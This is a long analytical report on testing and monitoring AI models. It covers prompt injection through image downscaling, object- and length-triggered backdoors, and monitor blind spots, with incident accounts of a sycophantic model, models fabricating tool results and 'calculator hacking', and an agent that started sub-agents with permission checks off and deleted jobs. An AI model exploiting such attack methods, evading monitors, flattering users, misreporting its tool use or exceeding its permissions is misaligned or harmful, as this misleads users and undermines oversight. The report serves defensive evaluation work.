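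A monitor that reads only transcripts must give the same verdict to two recordings with the same transcript, however good its classifier is. It cannot use a speaker's voice to tell a child from an adult or to detect distress. Similarly, an image caption such as "a person holding a sign" leaves out the text on the sign.

Suppose captions preserve the harmful part of 70% of harmful images, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful captions it receives. The monitor then catches 66.5% of the harmful images, and even a perfect classifier would catch only 70%. If the company tested the classifier only on text, it would measure the 95% catch rate but miss the larger problem, which is that captions omit the harmful part of 30% of harmful images.

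If the language model and the monitor both receive only the same transcript, the monitor misses none of the model's input. But if the model processes sound directly, it may respond to something the transcript leaves out. Replacing the transcription or captioning software can also change the number of alarms even when the assistant and its users have not changed, so the company should test and record those updates too.

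The alternative is to monitor the original inputs. OpenAI says it does this for ChatGPT Images 2.5, where a multimodal safety model checks all the text and images sent to the image generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also says that checks in GPT-Live can interrupt or end a conversation, but it doesn't specify whether they use the audio or a transcript.

A company that can afford to monitor only transcripts can estimate how much harm it misses by having people review a random sample of the original recordings. If they find no missed harm in 300 conversations, the rule of three puts the share of conversations with missed harm below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But if only one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor could miss every harmful conversation and the reviewers could still find none in their sample. They would learn more from a sample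 weighted towards the conversations most likely to be harmful, selected using information other than the transcripts, such as user reports.

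## When the check and the model receive different inputs

A monitor that reads captions misses whatever the captions leave out. The same can happen with any check that examines one version of an input while the model processes another. If the harmful part exists only in the model's version, even an accurate filter or a careful reviewer will miss it. This problem is separate from the lower refusal rates for images and audio, which can occur even when the check and the model receive the same request.

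### Where the two versions diverge

Software usually changes an input several times before a model processes it, starting by decoding the file. Two programs can decode the same image file into different pictures. For example, one may show transparent areas over a white background, while the other ignores the transparency and shows the colours stored underneath.

Image services often shrink the picture, while voice services may resample a recording and remove some frequencies. Text is converted to tokens, and some characters that are invisible on screen still become tokens unless the service deletes them before the text reaches the filter and the model.

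With a camera or microphone, the versions can differ before there is a file to inspect. Some microphones turn ultrasound into a signal in the audible range, so a voice assistant can receive a command that nobody in the room hears. Better microphones can suppress this, but a software update cannot replace the ones already in use.

Training data can have the same problem. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, so the content may change between the check and training. In a case study in MITRE's catalogue, researchers looked for expired domains that had once hosted such data and found that an attacker could buy enough of them to poison each of ten popular datasets. Comparing each file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with one recorded during the check would reveal the change, but would also flag harmless edits.

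### Resized images

Shrinking a picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 leaves one pixel for every 64 in the original. This removes fine detail and can make obvious some patterns that were hard to notice. An attacker can use this to hide text that is readable only in the smaller picture. If the model follows the text as an instruction, the attack is a prompt injection, which means it plants instructions in material a model reads.

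Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes successful attacks on several products, including Google's Gemini and Google Assistant. In one demonstration, a user gave a picture to Gemini's command-line tool, which then sent the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool showed no preview of the scaled-down picture, and its settings let it act through an outside service without asking the user. The security company reports no success rates, so its demonstrations don't show how often the attack works.

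Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, measured this on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash. They made 300 pictures with hidden text and asked each model to describe them, including any text. A judge model compared each description with the hidden text, without seeing the picture. An attack succeeded only if the model did not report the text at 512 × 512 pixels but did report it at the smaller size. The average success rates were:

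| Size after shrinking | Attack success rate |
|---:|---:|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the smallest size as a stress test rather than an estimate of what real services use. Many image encoders take images of 224 or 336 pixels a side, and the attack seldom worked at those sizes. However, these results may understate the risk from large uploads. Shrinking a 512-pixel image to 336 pixels reduces each side by only a third, but shrinking a 4,000-pixel phone photograph to 336 reduces it about twelvefold, more than the eightfold reduction in the stress test.

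The scoring rule also measures whether a model read the text, not whether the model acted on it. In a separate test, two web agents visited pages that contained the pictures. The Gemini agent noticed the hidden instruction in 68% of cases and the GPT-4o agent in 30%, but they took a relevant harmful action in only 4.0% and 3.7% of cases, respectively, compared with baseline rates of 2.3% and 1.7%. If each figure comes from 300 independent runs, neither increase is statistically significant.

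In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report much higher success on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using originals as large as 4,368 × 4,368 pixels. They adjusted each picture repeatedly in response to the model's answers, and succeeded in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 of 100 with another. The abstract gives 84.5%, which matches neither result. The trials used only 20 pictures. The paper also does not report whether the attacks also worked at full size, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to resizing.

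### Triggers that ordinary test files do not contain

The trigger for a backdoor can be an object in front of a camera. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, added a backdoor to the image models in copies of Android apps. When it detected a particular object in the picture, it replaced the model's answer with one the attacker had chosen. This worked without causing a crash in 54 of 116 apps, including a payment app with over 100 million downloads. MITRE's catalogue includes the exercise as a case study. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, still count backdoors among the primary threats to models on phones.

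On five standard image models, the backdoor lowered accuracy on 2,000 ordinary pictures by only 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the overall score might ignore such a small drop, but a paired comparison with the original model would make it obvious. A drop of 0.9 points means that at least 18 answers changed from right to wrong. Almost none would change from wrong to right, because the backdoor gives the same answer every time it mistakes something for the trigger. If 18 answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value below 0.00001, though the developer would still not know what the trigger was.

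The length of an input can also be a trigger. Language models receive information about each token's position as well as its content, so a model can learn to behave differently once the text reaches a certain length. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained four models to do this with ordinary text. On a news classification task, the attack worked more than 96% of the time on each model, with little loss of accuracy on other inputs. As few as 90 poisoned examples produced an average success rate of 91%.

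In another experiment, the trigger was a long conversation, so the user did not have to type anything unusual. The attack made the model try to email the conversation history to an outsider. The model tried this in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 78% of longer ones.

A test suite of stored photographs would contain the attacker's object only by coincidence. Short test prompts would not reach a length trigger, even if the same prompts would reach it in the live service, where the service adds its own instructions, earlier messages and retrieved documents. These additions can turn a 50-token question into a 2,000-token input.

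### Testing the whole pipeline

A company can avoid many of these gaps by sending test inputs through the same steps as a customer's, from the upload to the final action, instead of giving them directly to the model. In the resizing results, the same 300 pictures seemed dangerous at 64 pixels and much less so at 336, so a test at the wrong size can badly misjudge the risk. Testing the compressed model file that ships makes sense for the same reason.

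Pipeline tests are slower than direct ones, and they need dummy accounts so that a successful attack cannot expose real data. The company also has to repeat them when it changes its image software, because different libraries implement the same resizing method differently. It can detect such a change with little effort by running a few fixed patterns, such as checkerboards, through the pipeline at each release and comparing the results with saved copies.

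As well as sending an ordinary suite through the whole pipeline, the company has to add pictures with hidden text designed for its own resizing method, because the suite contains none. It also has to add prompts of many lengths. Wen and colleagues suggest giving a model similar inputs at controlled lengths and looking for abrupt changes in behaviour, but they did not test this.

Repeatedly doubling the prompt length from 64 to 131,072 tokens gives 12 lengths to test. With 100 prompts at each length, the company would need only 1,200 responses but about 26 million input tokens, half of them in the longest prompts. This test could catch a backdoor that activates above some length, but might miss one that activates only between, say, 900 and 950 tokens.

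Existing detectors did badly on backdoors triggered by input length. One removes unusual words from the input, but even at its most aggressive setting, the attack still worked 90.5% of the time. The small improvement came from shortening some inputs below the trigger length. BAIT, the scanner that tries to reconstruct an attacker's response, found none of the length backdoors. A third detector mixes other text into the input and checks whether the answers stay suspiciously similar. It worked only when the added text pushed the input past the trigger length.

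### Checking, logging and showing the processed input

A filter that examines a picture after resizing can catch text that appears only in the smaller version. This needs little extra computation if the company already runs a filter, but the filter must not resize the picture again in a different way. It must also recognise the text as harmful, which may be difficult if the text looks like an ordinary request.

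Altering the picture to destroy the hidden text is less promising. MITRE recommends methods such as compression, resampling and noise removal for protecting classifiers and other predictive models. When Zhao and colleagues tried five such alterations on hidden text, the attack succeeded 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 68% without them. The hidden text probably survived because it consists of coarse patterns, which these methods mostly preserve.

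A better detector compared each picture with nine smaller versions and rejected it if text appeared consistently in the small versions but not at full size. On 70 attack pictures, this reduced successful attacks from 43 to 17. Zhao and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the detector and one round of retraining. On 40 new pictures, the detector still reduced successful attacks from 17 to 6, though it rejected a smaller share of the attacks than before.

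The detector rejected none of 70 harmless pictures in the main test, but the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 4%. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless pictures a day might reject 40,000 of them. Examining ten versions of every picture also takes time and computation, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure the delay.

Logs can miss the same attacks that filters miss. MITRE recommends logging the inputs and outputs of deployed models, but does not specify which version of an input to keep. If a company saves only the uploaded picture, an investigator may find nothing wrong with it. The company should also save the picture that the model received or, for text, the tokens in their original order.

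An uncompressed 336 × 336 colour picture takes about 0.34 megabytes, so storing a million a day would take about 340 gigabytes daily. Saving the original file and the exact settings of each step takes less space, but works only if the company can reproduce the result later. Both kinds of log can hold private information, and neither stops an attack as it happens.

Trail of Bits recommends showing users the picture as the model receives it, even in command-line tools. In Vertex AI Studio, the interface showed the full-size picture while the model received a smaller one, so users could not see the hidden text. A preview would fix that, but people may stop looking at previews after the first few hundred, and an automated service may have nobody to show them to. A preview would also not help with a length trigger, because the text looks normal.

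The company could also stop resizing and limit the size of uploads. This would prevent hidden text from emerging when the company processes an image, but users would have to shrink large photographs themselves, possibly with software that has the same weakness.

A stronger defence, according to Trail of Bits, is to require confirmation before a model takes a sensitive action prompted by something it has read. Confirmation would have given the user in the calendar attack a chance to refuse. It does not depend on finding the hidden text, so it also protects against other kinds of prompt injection. However, it interrupts users and does not stop attacks that only make the model give a false answer.

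### Trials with real objects

To test their backdoor, Li and colleagues asked 30 people to take 12 photographs each, indoors, outdoors and as portraits. Nine of the 12 contained a trigger object. The researchers also tested the backdoor on computer-generated pictures, made by adding the trigger to existing photographs. The share of pictures with a trigger that activated the backdoor was:

| Trigger | Computer-generated pictures | Real photographs |
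|---|---:|---:|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 98.6% | 89.3% |
| Handwritten letter T | 94.1% | 58.1% |
| Face mask | 94.3% | 73.2% |

The computer-generated pictures made the attack look more reliable than it was, especially for the handwritten letter. A company can still use them to try many objects, angles and lighting conditions cheaply, then photograph the objects that seem most dangerous.

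Real-world trials take a lot of work. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* used 3,205 pictures of 10 volunteers to test seven objects as triggers on face recognition. Because a tester has to choose the objects in advance, such trials are much better at measuring a known threat than at finding an unknown trigger.

For the Android apps, it would take less effort to check that nobody has replaced the model. Of the 62 apps on which the attack failed, 34 had protection against modified copies, such as checking the app's signature when it runs. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker might still bypass this protection by intercepting a model that the app downloads later or by changing one in the phone's storage.

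### Comparing independent sensors

MITRE's countermeasure "Predictive AI Multi-Sensor Fusion" (AML.M0009) recommends using independent sensors, ideally of different kinds or with different viewpoints, so that an attacker cannot control the result by deceiving only one of them. For example, a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a van might fool a camera, but lidar would measure a flat surface. MITRE gives no figures on how well this works.

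The benefit depends on how independent the sensors' errors are. If an attack fools a camera 60% of the time and a lidar sensor 10% of the time, it fools both 6% of the time if the errors are independent, but up to 10% if they are not. The sensors also need to measure the same thing. Lidar can help confirm that a road sign exists but may be unable to read it, so it offers little protection against a sticker that makes a camera misread the sign.

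Extra sensors cost money and need regular calibration, and the system needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. If two sensors each miss an object in 1% of frames, independently, they disagree in about 2% of frames, or about 36 times a minute at 30 frames a second. Waiting for a disagreement to last several frames would remove many of these false alarms, but would also delay the response to a real attack.

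Combining all the sensor readings in one model can undo the protection that comparing them provides, since a backdoor in that model could respond to a trigger from a single sensor. Using a separate model for each sensor and comparing their conclusions avoids this, provided the models were not trained on the same poisoned data. Comparing sensors does not help with an uploaded picture, because the company has no second view of the scene.

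## Regressions found in deployed systems

Some regressions have passed every check and reached users. In most of the cases developers have described publicly, answers got worse but nobody showed that the model had become easier to attack. A few cases concerned security. Outside researchers who have audited commercial models can often detect that a model has changed, but it is harder for them to tell whether it has become less secure.

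### Losses of quality

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

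OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. But OpenAI's measures in such tests included thumbs ratings, so the A/B test may have shared the new training signal's weakness of favouring answers that pleased people. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked it.

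OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that there was a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The fault lasted only about four days, but 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good.

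The update may have harmed people who relied on ChatGPT for advice, but OpenAI did not report that it made the model easier to misuse. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so the update may have correctly passed them.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described two groups of faults that arose outside the model's weights. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults in the servers that ran Claude in 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers faults in the company's programming tool in 2026.

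| Fault | Period | Days |
|---|---|---:|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Compiler fault in choosing tokens | Late August to 12 September 2025 | About 18 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 |

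The first fault sent some short requests to servers set up for very long inputs. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid this third fault. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

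Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases, but its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones until late that month. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, records that the company had found the causes by 12 September.

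The routing fault would have been hard to detect even with tests on the live service. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, but after a routine load-balancing change it affected 16% in the worst hour. If one in ten misrouted requests fails as a result, and 10% of verdicts change between test runs anyway, a statistical power calculation shows that detecting the early fault would take about 1.2 million prompts, compared with about 3,100 at the peak. Some users were also affected more than the average suggests, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server.

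Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. Testing on production systems is a sensible response to a routing fault, because a test that bypasses the router cannot detect one.

Anthropic made the first of the Claude Code changes deliberately, because internal tests had shown that less reasoning made answers slightly worse but much faster. The tests had measured the loss of quality, but Anthropic underestimated how much it would matter to users.

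The second change was supposed to discard Claude's old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug made it discard reasoning on every later turn, so Claude increasingly worked without the reasoning behind its earlier decisions. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions.

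The third change was an instruction for Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. It passed several weeks of internal testing. During the later investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. A single drop among many evaluations could be chance, but that is less likely here because both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed it.

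Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to remove lines one at a time to measure their effects. More of its staff will use the same version as customers. The company also gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, which found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This was easier than catching the bug before release, because the engineers already knew which code to examine and supplied the other repositories it depended on.

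### Losses of security

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, had three incidents in 2025 that came from changes to its instructions. In February, an employee told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A company cofounder said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, Fortune (2025) reports. Users could read Grok's system prompt, and xAI reversed the change after they pointed it out.

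On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, users spotted the fault, which lasted several hours. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that had bypassed code review. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

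The July incident had a different cause, an update to other software that added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Grok then produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the instructions led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones, instead of answering responsibly or refusing.

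xAI said that it normally tests a new model by itself, then tests the complete bot with its system prompt. Those results are weak evidence about a bot whose prompt has since been altered by other software. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. It deleted the instructions, simulated the threads that had triggered the behaviour, and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

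The measures promised in May did not prevent this. Reviewing employees' edits to a prompt does not catch text that another program adds afterwards. A more direct check is to record the full prompt the model receives and compare it with the approved one.

The incident also affected a later version of the bot, Grok 4. The following week, xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI changed the prompt again.

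The July incident was a security regression, because users could manipulate Grok into producing hateful content more easily than before. The February and May incidents were a different kind of security failure, in which someone with access to the prompt manipulated Grok. There is no evidence that Grok had become easier for outsiders to manipulate in those two cases.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so the logs would not have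 shown the failure.

The classifiers had never run on that traffic, so this was not strictly a regression, and comparing each version with the previous one would have found no change. Sending the same harmful test prompts through the contractor platforms and the public service would probably have revealed the difference, but Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk.

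Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read those 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring if Sonnet 5 rarely misses harmful conversations. A random sample of unflagged exchanges would help to check that, but it would have to be very large. If staff read 3,000 and found nothing harmful, there could still be about 133,000 harmful exchanges in the whole period, by the rule of three.

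A second incident also involved contractors. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few of them had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it. No evaluation of the model could have caught this, because the fault was in how access to it was controlled.

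### Changed behaviour or lost ability

Customers can look for regressions themselves by sending the same prompts to different versions of a model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way. The first edition of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

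Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the test contained only prime numbers. The March version of GPT-4 usually answered that a number was prime, while the June version usually answered that it was not. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, although neither can tell whether a number is prime. The test therefore showed that GPT-4's answers had changed, but not that it had lost an ability.

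Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added an equal number of composite numbers to the test. With this prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% in the June version, which is close to guessing. This was partly because the June version was less willing to work through the problem step by step when asked. It might still have been able to solve the problem with a different prompt.

"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" also reports that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June 2023 version added formatting marks around the code. These marks could break a customer's software, but removing them would fix many of the programs.

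GPT-4 became harder to misuse over the same period. It directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a well-known jailbreak added, the share fell from 78% to 31%. A customer who took the prime-number score as a sign of general decline would have been wrong about security.

A change in behaviour can matter for security even when the model loses no ability. In the fine-tuning experiments, models stopped refusing many harmful requests that they still represented internally as harmful. An attacker benefits from the missing refusal even if the model could have refused with a different prompt.

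Model updates can also weaken a company's own safeguards. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2024), Ma, Yang and Kästner found that updates to a language model could make an existing prompt for detecting toxic comments less accurate and change which prompt design worked best. A company that uses such a prompt as a filter may start letting through more abuse even though it has changed nothing itself.

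### Audits of commercial model services

Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, and some may compress it, fine-tune it or add a watermark without telling customers. Because the original weights are public, a customer can use them as a baseline. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a way to do this in *Model Equality Testing*:

1. Send a set of prompts to the service and to a copy of the original model with the same settings, and collect several responses to each.
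2. Measure how much the two sets of responses differ, using maximum mean discrepancy, which also serves to detect drift in traffic.
3. Calculate the p-value for this difference. If it is below a chosen level, such as 5%, conclude that the service differs.

The second step scores how similar two responses are, and a simple position-by-position comparison worked well. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of about 77% across the alterations the researchers tried. For 25 prompts, that is about 250 responses from the service, few enough for an ordinary customer to collect.

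Tests in summer 2024 covered 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model) that offered four Llama models. Eleven gave responses that differed from those of Meta's published weights. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would account for only one or two of these. Some of the 20 endpoints that passed may also have differed, because a test that detects 77% of real differences will typically miss about three for every ten it finds.

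In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tested how well such audits work when a provider tries to evade them. Methods that relied only on text had difficulty detecting subtle substitutions, such as a quantized copy, and substitutions made for only some requests. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many services do not provide them.

Frequent checks can be cheap where an API provides log probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly asked a model for a single token and compared the average log probabilities over time. This method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. A customer could use it to decide when to rerun a security suite, but it would make a poor release gate by itself because it also detects changes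 that have no practical effect.

None of these tests measures security directly. A service may differ from the original weights because of harmless rounding, or because it runs a compressed copy that refuses fewer harmful requests. To find out which, an auditor can send the same harmful prompts to the service and the reference model and compare the responses with a paired test. Closed models usually have no public weights for comparison, so an outsider can detect changes over time but cannot check whether the first version was sound.

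### Failures missing from the record

Developers choose which incidents to describe and how to explain them. InfoQ (2026) reports that after the 2026 Claude Code faults, some commenters praised Anthropic for publishing a detailed account. One questioned whether Anthropic had discarded old reasoning to reduce delays, as the company said, or to save money. Outsiders have few ways to settle such questions. A company that publishes its failures may also look less safe than one that never investigates them, so the number of published incidents is a poor way to compare companies.

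The public record is biased towards faults that users notice, as are test suites built from past incidents. Flattery, stray Thai characters and Grok's praise for Hitler all prompted complaints or quick action. The Grok fault lasted 16 hours, whereas the classifier gap, which had disabled its own logging, lasted eleven months.

Monitoring can leave gaps too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the same report, lists the share of internal traffic that Anthropic's offline monitors examine. The incidents in cybersecurity tests that led the company to raise its risk rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. If a monitor samples each request independently at that rate, it has an 18% chance of examining at least one of 100 harmful requests.

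In another case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, where it ran outside Anthropic's logging and monitoring. Outdated instructions led it to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. The missing jobs revealed the problem, but an agent that had only copied data might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

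Even a large retrospective search may not establish how many incidents there were. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three security incidents. These were test runs, so they do not show how often such incidents happen in live services. US Representative Casar's office sent a follow-up letter asking which period, models and types of evaluation the review covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other incidents. After finding the classifier gap, Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

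## Whether tests before release predict behaviour after release

Several regressions that reached users had passed their developers' tests. A developer can find out how far to trust such tests by using them to predict how often a new model will misbehave, then measuring the same behaviour after release. OpenAI has done this and found that replaying past conversations predicts changes in common failures better than a set of difficult prompts does, although some of its predictions were badly wrong. Such predictions are becoming harder to make from artificial tests, because models increasingly detect that they are being tested.

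### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay past conversations with a model that OpenAI has not yet released. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
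3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Freeze the instructions for the judge that labels each kind of misbehaviour, and use its labels to estimate how common each will be.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Freezing the judge's instructions keeps the rates before and after release comparable, although the forecasts are still about what the judge will flag.

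The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven categories were kinds of disallowed content, including help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were close to being real predictions, because the researchers analysed the earlier releases retrospectively. They registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, improved the simulation after the release, and registered a second set on 20 April 2026, the day before any of them looked at the results.

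### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a suite of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this suite with the simulation on disallowed content, using cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted it in 7 (54%).

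Three of the suite's six misses were on extremism, where no version failed any of the prompts, so the suite could not show a change. Only the simulation was right in five of the 13 cases, and there were no cases where only the suite was right. An exact McNemar test on that split gives p = 0.06, which slightly overstates the evidence because the same categories recur from one release to the next. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the suite 16 times.

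The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the predictions look more accurate than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, and any method that separates the common kinds from the rare ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, compared with about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

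The researchers had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than this assumption of no change. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer can't know in advance which categories will change, but the simulation is worth running because a forecast of no change can never predict a regression.

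These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were very accurate. The worst was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. This became three times as common, but the forecast was 21 times too low and implied that the problem would almost disappear.

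Calculator hacking also provides the only evidence on whether the audit can find new problems. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later audited a simulation of that release. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common, so finding it is only weak evidence that the audit can find rarer ones.

### Environment error and traffic error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation runs the model differently from the live service, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by also replaying conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. If r(A → B) is the rate when model A replies to conversations taken from model B, and r(A) is model A's real rate, then

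r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ]

The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate, so it is 1 for a perfect forecast. The first factor on the right is the environment error. Both of its rates come from GPT-5.4 in conversations with GPT-5.4's users, so any difference between them beyond chance must come from the simulation. The second factor is the traffic error. It compares two sets of replies by the same model in the same simulation, where each set responds to conversations from a different period.

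Errors from the environment and the traffic can offset each other. If the environment makes a rate three times too low and the traffic makes it twice too high, the forecast is only 1.5 times too low, and a developer might trust the simulation too much.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replies were generated with different software from the live service, a mismatch OpenAI has since corrected. Errors caused by changes in what users ask are harder to eliminate, because nobody can fully predict those changes.

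Changes in traffic still affect how often a model misbehaves. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within a single release than it did between releases. The researchers therefore think it may be better to sample only the most recent conversations. However, OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When that model had no extra information, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6%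 of the time. When it also had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart. Realism alone is not enough for a security test, because a realistic session can still omit a file that would have led the agent to misbehave.

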